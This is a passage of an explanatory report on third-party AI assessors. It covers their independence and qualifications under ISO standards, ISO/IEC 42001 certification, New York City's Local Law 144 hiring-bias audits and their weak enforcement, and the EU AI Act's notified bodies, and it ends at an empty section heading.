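# Third-party assessors for AI safety testing: independence, qualification and scarcity

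## What makes an assessor independent and qualified

In third-party AI assessment, someone who does not build, buy or use an AI system tests it, or examines the company behind it, and reports the findings. Other industries have long relied on this practice. Accounting firms audit listed companies, and laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them. The practice is recent in AI, but laws, certification schemes and developers' pledges increasingly call for it. Assessors include evaluators, who test what a system does or can do, and auditors, who check evidence against a stated standard or claim.

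Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer may fail to see the risks its system creates for other people, and that the staff who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that wants to release it. Several of the paper's authors belong to organisations that carry out AI assessments, so they have a stake in the demand for such work. An outside assessor improves on the developer's own judgement only if it is skilled enough to find problems and independent enough of the developer to report them.

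### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies sort assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own product, as when a company's in-house team attacks a new chatbot before release. In a second-party assessment, the customer examines the product. IBM told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that every organisation deploying an AI system should first roughly assess the system's potential for harm, according to NTIA's *independent evaluations*. A bank that did this for a chatbot it had bought would be acting as a second party. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the developer nor the customer.

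*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department would qualify. Brundage and colleagues reject that definition and consider a company's internal audit department too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

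Even under the strict definition, a third-party assessor need only be a separate organisation, and it can still depend on the developer for its income. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides outside auditors, all of them third parties, into those whom the developer selects or pays and those independent of it, such as government bodies, government-appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups.

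### Testing, auditing, attesting and certifying

Testing a system means running it and recording what it does. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, sets out the steps for language models. The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and the exact ability it should measure, then chooses questions. These should be neither too easy nor too hard, and the model should not have seen them in training. The evaluator next works out how to get the model's best performance, a step known as capability elicitation. An evaluator who skips this step may report that a model lacks an ability it has. The evaluator also compares the automatic grader's marks with human marks on a sample of answers. The guidance covers only automated tests with existing question sets,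 not adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

An auditor of an organisation interviews people, watches processes and reads records, then compares the findings with a written standard, and may never use the model itself. Brundage and colleagues use *verification* for the narrower job of checking whether one claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

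Attestation also starts from a claim. NTIA's *purpose of evaluation* includes the accounting firm PwC's version for AI, in which a company's management asserts that the company complies with a given standard and a third party then gives assurance on that assertion. An attestation can therefore be accurate but not answer a buyer's question, if management chose to assert something else. Certification goes further, because a third party itself formally states that a product or organisation meets a standard. The statement usually applies for a limited period, and the third party can withdraw it.

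Buck, a writer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. METR, a non-profit evaluator, generates facts when it tests a model for dangerous abilities. It analyses evidence when it reviews a risk report that the developer Anthropic has written about its own model. Buck doubts that the same organisation should do both, since they require different skills, and he finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine them. Brundage and colleagues would answer that an audit has to include both, because testing a model in isolation can miss risks that arise from the company around it. Their proposal to let a lead auditor hire specialists partly addresses his concern. Either way, a good record in testing is weak evidence that a firm can audit, and vice versa.

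*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that over half did not specify who the auditor was. Many of the works called audits resembled evaluations more than formal audits. About two thirds were concepts or proposals, so these findings describe the literature better than they describe paid audit work.

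The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of companies that build the most capable models, sees a more modest role for outside assessments. It holds that they can, where appropriate, confirm a developer's safety claims and supplement its expertise. On this view, the developer decides when to seek an assessment.

### The chain from developer to government

Suppose a company that sells a customer-service chatbot wants a certificate for how it manages AI. The company first checks itself by listing the chatbot's risks, deciding which ones to accept, running tests and keeping records. A certifier, an assessor that issues certificates, then checks whether these arrangements meet the standard. An accreditation body checks the certifier for competence and impartiality. At the top, a government decides whose accreditation it will recognise.

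The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies, illustrates what accreditation involves. It has a row for every clause that a certifier must satisfy. The certifier enters which part of its manual covers the clause, and the board's assessors mark it as compliant or not and add comments. Accreditation staff may also observe an audit, but they do not repeat it, and nobody above the certifier examines the chatbot.

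Accreditation bodies use different standards for different kinds of assessor. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish these standards.

| Standard | Kind of assessor | What the assessor examines | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | An organisation's policies, processes and records | A certificate for the organisation |
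| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | An item, by a defined method | A test result |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A product against set requirements | A certificate for the product |

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must show that its staff are competent, that its methods are valid, and that it manages risks to its impartiality. It does not have to be a third party, so a manufacturer's own laboratory can be accredited. ISO/IEC 17065 has stricter rules on independence. A certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, and the people who evaluate a product may not also decide on its certificate. Product certifiers rely on test results, which must come from testing that meets ISO/IEC 17025.

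Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and bodies from different countries review one another against it. Some governments also approve assessors. In the European Union, member states designate notified bodies, the organisations that carry out certain legally required checks of high-risk AI systems, known as conformity assessments.

People disagree about how directly governments should take part in audits. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all American. In aviation, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Governments were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, where the risks were uncertain, and where the evidence was sensitive or expensive to check. Stein and colleagues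 concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced models and could leave audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. They did not measure which way of dividing the work catches more faults.

At the start of 2026, much of the system for accrediting and overseeing assessors did not exist for those who assess frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme for these assessors and, above it, an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Evaluators did have AEF-1, a first set of standards from a group called the AI Evaluator Forum. The standards require them, among other things, to disclose conflicts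 of interest.

### Four ways to lose independence

Accountants sort the threats to an auditor's independence into self-interest, self-review, familiarity and pressure. Each has a counterpart in AI.

Self-interest is the most obvious threat to independence. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing. Excluding them all might leave too few qualified people, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only the lead auditor from holding direct equity in the audited company and would require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Fees create the same threat for the firm as a whole. Rules in other fields treat a client as a risk to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An assessor that earned all its fees equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each and exceed both limits with every client. Brundage and colleagues concede that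 AI may need a higher threshold, which would mean accepting more dependence because the market is small. Economists have run experiments in other industries to test whether fees bias auditors' findings.

A firm that audits the results of its own advice may have to report faults in its own work. For example, a firm might serve as a company's external data protection officer, help write the rules for the data behind an AI product, and later audit the management system that contains those rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore forbids certifiers to offer consultancy on management systems at all. It also forbids them to perform internal audits for their certified clients. If a certifier has performed internal audits for a company, it should wait two years before certifying that company.

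Familiarity is harder to prevent with rules. The field is small and people move between developers and assessors, so an engineer might audit former colleagues within months of leaving a developer, or audit a company they hope will hire them. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period for moves in both directions. Where a long one would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, without leading the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could then be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing, would help.

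AI evaluators face a pressure that financial auditors seldom do, because they need the developer's permission to look inside an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators getting access through individually negotiated contracts, with strict confidentiality, in which developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report has reason to fear losing access to the next model. Fixing the fee in advance does not remove this fear, which also affects non-profit evaluators who take no fee.

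A reader of Buck's post compared the position of such assessors to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron because the client was too big to lose. Buck agreed that the tension was worrying but thought Redwood mostly avoided it because Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers. Without those relationships, however, an assessor may have to rely on public information. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers this way, at first gave Google a poor mark on security because Google had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result. An assessor without access can look uninformed if it marks a developer down for disclosing little, but giving the developer the benefit of the doubt would reward it for withholding information.

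### Independence in fact and in appearance

An assessor is independent in fact if no tie to the developer affects the findings, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect such a tie. An assessor can have one kind of independence without the other. An evaluator with no shares in the developer, no friends there and a fixed fee may still tone down a finding to keep access to the next model, while a colleague whose pension fund holds a small stake in the company may be honest.

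Rules on independence mostly govern appearance, because nobody can observe whether an assessor is actually impartial. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1 must identify threats to their impartiality, show how they deal with them and record any remaining risk. The listed sources of these threats include ownership, finances, contracts, personnel and commissions for bringing in clients. Certifiers must also consult interested parties, with no single interest predominating, on matters that include public perception. The client still has considerable influence. It chooses which certifier to apply to, and it learns the names of the audit team early enough to object to any member, though the certifier has to change the team only if the objection is valid.

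*Audit Cards (2025)* proposes a template for AI evaluation reports that includes how the assessor was selected, what conflicts of interest exist, and how pay and other incentives work. Disclosure matters most where readers cannot check the evidence. Buck points to reports whose conclusions rest on facts they do not state, so readers learn only that an assessor saw private information and found things acceptable. Such a report can protect legitimate secrets, but its value then depends almost entirely on trust in whoever signed it.

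### Qualified firms and qualified people

A firm's qualification depends on its resources and procedures as well as the skill of its staff. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier must have enough competent auditors for its volume of work. Someone competent must watch each new auditor conduct an audit, and people who did not carry out the audit must decide on the certificate. The certifier also needs procedures for complaints and appeals, and cover for its liabilities. A laboratory's accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is tied to particular kinds of test, so competence in one does not carry over to another. This is a problem for AI because there are few agreed methods. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems.

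The most detailed requirements for individual assessors in AI apply to auditors of AI management systems. They come from ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. BSI, Britain's national standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers (BSI, 2025). It reported that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them also developed AI. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it benefits when buyers prefer accredited certifiers.

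Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor must have:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- at least ten audit days, or three audits of management systems, in the past five years and under a more experienced auditor
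- up-to-date knowledge, through continuing training and audits

An audit team leader must have taken part in at least three management-system audits and worked under someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. The leader's own three audits can cover quality management or information security instead of AI. Few people have conducted three audits against a standard when it is new, so for up to two years after the year these rules were published, until the end of 2027, three information-security audits can replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

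These requirements are sensible for an auditor of organisations, but they would not qualify anyone to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The team must know machine-learning methods and be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system, but none of the experience requirements involves running a test on a model. For frontier audits, Brundage and colleagues want deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. They expect few organisations to have all this, so they recommend consortia and subcontracting. ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, forbids certifiers to outsource audits to other organisations, although they may contract individual auditors. The ban keeps responsibility with one organisation but excludes any skill the certifier cannot hire.

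The standard is stricter about advice than the one it builds on. Certifiers may not consult for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and they may not recommend specific solutions during an audit. They also may not avoid the ban on internal audits by calling one an "inspection" or "assessment".

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

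ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and controls an organisation uses to run its AI. Manimbo, who leads AI and ISO services at the audit firm Schellman and so has a commercial interest in the standard, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard does not regulate AI outputs or prescribe technical approaches.

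In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors study the documents and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they check whether the company has put the system into effect and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. If they find a major failure to meet the standard, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected it before granting the certificate. For a minor failure, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits at least once a calendar year and a renewal audit in the third year. The first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months of the decision to certify. In surveillance audits, the auditors review changes, complaints and earlier failures, but they don't have to cover the whole system.

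Suppose the chatbot company's policy requires a test for harmful medical advice before each release and allows a failure rate of up to 2%. The auditors can ask who set the limit and why, read the latest test record, and check that somebody blocked a release that failed. They do not have to ask the chatbot any medical questions. If the company's test was badly designed and the true failure rate is 10%, a capable auditor might notice a weakness in the method, but no step in the audit measures the rate. A competitor with a limit of 0.1% and a much better test could hold the same certificate.

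Manimbo notes that organisations can choose the scope of their certification, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A client may also declare some information, such as source code or raw data, too sensitive to show. The certifier then has to decide whether it can audit adequately without that information. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

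Under the rules for certifiers, every certificate must carry a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and clients may not use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has passed. Audit reports must include a disclaimer that the auditors worked from samples.

There is still a case for auditing management. Manimbo holds that many AI failures come from unclear responsibility, poor oversight and weak monitoring, which a test of one model on one day would miss. Kim and colleagues argue more carefully, treating process and outcome as complementary but incomplete signals of quality. Their method examines both, through interviews and through data, models and experimental results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a private company and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and found it usable and able to turn up issues particular to each system.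 They acknowledge that they have not shown that better processes cause better-behaved systems, which would take long studies across many fields.

The gap between the certificate and the product grows over time. A developer may change its model, safety settings or surrounding software many times between yearly audits, and Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that certificates should name the model version and configuration they are based on, and expire or be downgraded if either changes materially. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certified company to report major changes to its management system without delay, but a new version of the chatbot released under the same procedures does not necessarily count as such a change.

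## New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring software

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an outside assessor calculate each year how applicants of different sexes and races fare. This audit tests the product's results, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate such audits for commercial systems. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, so researchers and state auditors have had time to check what employers did.

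### What the law covers and requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers a tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, helps to make employment decisions, and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Employment decisions include screening applicants as well as choosing whom to hire or promote. The law does not cover software that only searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet job applicants.

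The third condition depends more on how the employer uses the software than on the software itself. A tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score more weight than any other criterion could therefore need an audit when another employer renting the same program does not.

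An employer or employment agency that uses a covered tool must:

- make sure that an independent auditor has audited it within the past year
- publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose group is unknown
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess

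Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. The law applies only to employers and agencies, although most employers rent their tools from vendors, many of which are based outside the city's jurisdiction.

An employer that gets a bad result only has to publish it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figures could help someone bring a case under them.

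### Who may carry out the audit

In its first draft of the rule, DCWP (2022) accepted as independent any person or group not involved in using or developing the tool. That would have let in a colleague from another department. The final wording, in DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, is stricter. The auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment on all issues" within the audit's scope. An auditor fails the test if they:

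- work for the employer or agency that will use the tool, or for the vendor that developed or distributes it
- took part in using, developing or distributing the tool, wherever they work now
- have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer, agency or vendor

These exclusions deal with shareholdings and people auditing their own work. They do not mention the audit fee, which the employer or vendor pays to an auditor it chooses, or other services the auditor sells to the same client.

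The rule doesn't require auditors to have any particular degree, training or experience, and DCWP neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. Some people objected while the city was drafting the rule. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, one member of the public asked the city to regulate auditors as well as tools. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, complained in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the law defined the statistic to report but not the procedures that would make an audit adequate.

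### The impact ratio

The required statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a program screens the applications of 200 men and 200 women for a job.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced by the program | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |

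The auditor repeats this calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators of employment discrimination have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.84 would look acceptable by that standard. A ratio below 0.8 invites investigation, but the ratio alone neither proves nor rules out illegal discrimination.

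Suppose another 100 people applied without stating their sex, and 50 of them advanced. The employer has to publish the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the calculation. If they were 50 men and 50 women, and 35 of the men and 15 of the women advanced, the true selection rates across all applicants would be 54% for men and 39.6% for women, a ratio of 0.73. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 published audits and showed that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

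Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers may use the scores very differently. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

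Auditors do not have to cover age or disability, or check whether candidates who score highly do the job well. They may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, this exception removed a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

The auditor also has wide freedom to choose data. An employer may rely on figures pooled from several employers if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time, and the pooled data may come from hiring for quite different jobs. If the auditor decides that there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that the rules also let the auditor,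 or some future standards body, decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What auditors reported

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). The auditors had little trouble with the arithmetic but found it much harder to get the data.

Vendors often held the data, but the law did not require them to share it, and some auditors ran into confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Clients also resisted. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, with clients first claiming that they must have sent the wrong data. Another said a client had concluded that its tool could not be biased because the company did not collect data on ethnicity or gender.

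City rules forbid auditors to fill gaps in demographic data by guessing, but interviewees reported that guessing still happens, often based on applicants' names. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female. An audit based on that assumption cannot show how the tool treated women.

One auditor said in an interview that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said they would not do so themselves. The formula leaves some room for this because it compares each group with whichever group did best in the chosen data. Interviews with auditors are a poor way to learn how often this happens, because few would admit to doing it.

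Many interviewees audited companies with which they already had a relationship, and several sold advice on data or responsible AI alongside the audit. Two found advisory work more lucrative than the audits and refused to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Others thought the law allowed advice, and one argued that clients needed help with their data before a good audit was possible. That may be true, but an auditor who gives such help then reviews their own work. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit because they considered it independent, but the final rule excludes this.

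### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues tested compliance by imitating job seekers. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed something.

They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%. Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

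The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, which would tend to raise the count. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants, which would tend to lower the count.

A later and longer search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering the 116 audits they analysed. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report they cite found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The gap does not measure lawbreaking, because much of that software may not be covered by the law and some of the companies may not hire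 in New York.

An employer without a published audit may use no covered tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Nobody outside the company can tell which, a problem that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The city does not collect the reports in one place, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erases the earlier results.

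### What the state found when it checked the city

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The 17 potential violations may not involve 17 different companies, and no court or agency has ruled on them. Even so, the city missed problems that other public auditors found.

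*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's website, reports that DCWP relied on complaints and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls, the city directed only three correctly. Complaints are also hard to file because DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, which a candidate can hardly know if the employer has not disclosed it. The Comptroller's office said in a summary reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that DCWP had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. So an employer that ignored the law completely was less likely to get caught than one that complied badly. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

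DCI reports that DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026, Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. DCWP also issued a policy statement warning companies about algorithms that harm consumers or workers. WilmerHale lists several large actions in other areas, including a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, but reports no case under Local Law 144.

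The requirements for auditors have not changed. In July 2026 the city's website still listed the rule that took effect in 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, and that study may lead to changes.

### Why so few audits appeared

The most direct evidence concerns employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 employers that completed Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said it did not. Some were probably right, and the sample was small and self-selected, with 26 replies to 387 emails. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues also complained about the definition of a covered tool, and one said that it "creates huge loopholes". Interviewees familiar with the law's drafting said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow it. Civil society groups had asked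 the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition because they thought employers would use it to exempt themselves, but the city kept it, as industry wanted.

Weak enforcement made it safer for employers to exempt themselves, since even those with doubtful reasons had little cause to expect a challenge. The Comptroller's staff also identified potential violations from outside the companies, which suggests that exemptions don't fully explain the low number of audits. Stricter enforcement under the same definition would probably produce more audits, but DCWP would first have to find out how each employer uses its software.

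The price of an audit seems to matter less. Some clients asked whether an audit was a good use of resources, but several auditors had clients who declined to publish an audit of a covered tool after paying for it. Those clients more likely feared a discrimination case, because a published ratio below 0.8 gives regulators and claimants evidence. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is the smaller risk.

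The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the study began. Employers may have had other reasons for withholding or removing reports, such as having stopped using the tool, but the published audits cannot be assumed to be a fair sample of hiring software.

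There is little sign that a shortage of auditors kept employers from getting audits. Wright and colleagues suggest that some reports may have been missing because employers were waiting for an auditor in a new industry, but none of the survey answers they describe mentions this. The auditors interviewed talked about reluctant clients and vendors, not about having more work than they could handle. The basic test also takes little labour. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate compliance with the law.

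The market may still be concentrated. Three firms produced more than half of the published audits, according to a 2025 academic study cited in AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. Auditors could be in short supply if thousands of employers needed an audit at once. For now demand is low, and anyone without a disqualifying tie may enter the market because the city requires no proof of competence. A requirement like the four years of relevant work in ISO/IEC 42006 would exclude some of these auditors, and so few employers buy audits that it is hard to know whether enough auditors would remain.

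## The European Union's AI rules: too few designated assessors and a postponed deadline

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is stricter about assessors than New York City's law. When it requires an outside assessment of a high-risk AI system, the assessor must normally be a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated after checking its independence and competence. But the Act requires these assessments for only a few kinds of system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, six days before the first of them were due to apply.

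### Which systems need a notified body

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and recognising people by their faces. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party assessment.

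Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who does the assessing:

| System | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring | The developer |
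| Biometric systems whose developer has fully applied the relevant standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Under the AI Act, a company that sells a CV-screening program in Paris can check the program itself, without an outside assessor. An employer that relies on the same program in New York needs an outside audit every year, though the auditor has less to check than the Paris company does.

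Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Developers may assess these systems themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet a law's requirements) or common specifications (the Commission's substitute). If neither exists, or the developer has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess the system. A public supervisory authority does this instead if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

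Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The European Union clarified in 2026 that putting AI in a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

Missing standards therefore add to the work of notified bodies. A developer of face-recognition software could assess itself against a finished standard, but until one exists it has to find an outside assessor.

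The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, including hiring. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A lack of assessors could therefore keep hiring software under self-assessment even if self-assessment works badly.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, a public body that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. The member state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body. The European Commission's *Article 28* bars the authority from selling assessments or consultancy, and bars the staff who assess an applicant from deciding on its designation. The authority needs enough staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law.

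Designation then proceeds as follows:

1. The applicant applies in the member state where it is established. The European Commission's *Article 29* requires it to describe the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI system it claims to understand. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one, and otherwise supplies documents to prove its competence.
2. The authority checks the applicant against the Act's requirements for independence and competence.
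3. If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which is where the term "notified body" comes from.
4. The Commission and the other member states can object within two weeks if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, or within two months if it does not, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*. If nobody objects, the applicant can start work. If somebody does, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

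The Commission must publish and update a list of notified bodies (European Commission, *Article 35*) and investigate when there is reason to doubt a body's competence (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*).

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI system. In 2026 the European Union added a list of codes that applicants and authorities must use to specify which kinds. Some codes stand for a product law or a type of biometric system, and others for a technology. To assess software that spots banned fans on a stadium's cameras, an organisation would need the codes for both remote biometric identification and machine learning on images and video. Generative AI has its own code, and AI agents come under a code for emerging technologies.

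Because of these codes, the total number of notified bodies is a poor measure of capacity. Twenty notified bodies would be no help to the developer of a voice-based emotion recogniser if none held the codes for both emotion recognition and audio.

### Independence and competence under Article 31

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not take a direct part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything, consultancy in particular, that could conflict with their independent judgement. Several of the New York auditors whom researchers interviewed sold both audits and advice, and would have to give up one under these rules.

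The ban on consultancy is meant to stop assessors from reviewing their own work. Article 31 doesn't limit the share of income a notified body may earn from one client, or set a waiting period for an engineer who moves to a notified body from a developer. The developer also chooses its notified body and normally pays for the assessment. It must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to try several and keep the most lenient.

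Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff at all times with experience of the relevant AI systems and data. It does not specify how many years of experience or how many audits they need, unlike ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems. The notifying authority has to judge what is enough, and may find it hard to tell a strong applicant from a weak one if it has no AI specialists of its own.

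Notified bodies may give work to outside specialists, which ISO/IEC 42006 mostly forbids. They remain responsible for the result and need their own staff to have enough expertise to evaluate the specialists' work. A testing company that knows cameras well could hire a university laboratory to measure how often face-recognition software confuses two people, but it would need someone on staff who could tell if the laboratory had chosen unsuitable photographs. Using outside specialists may help where expertise is rare, though several notified bodies could end up depending on the same few people.

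### What the notified body examines

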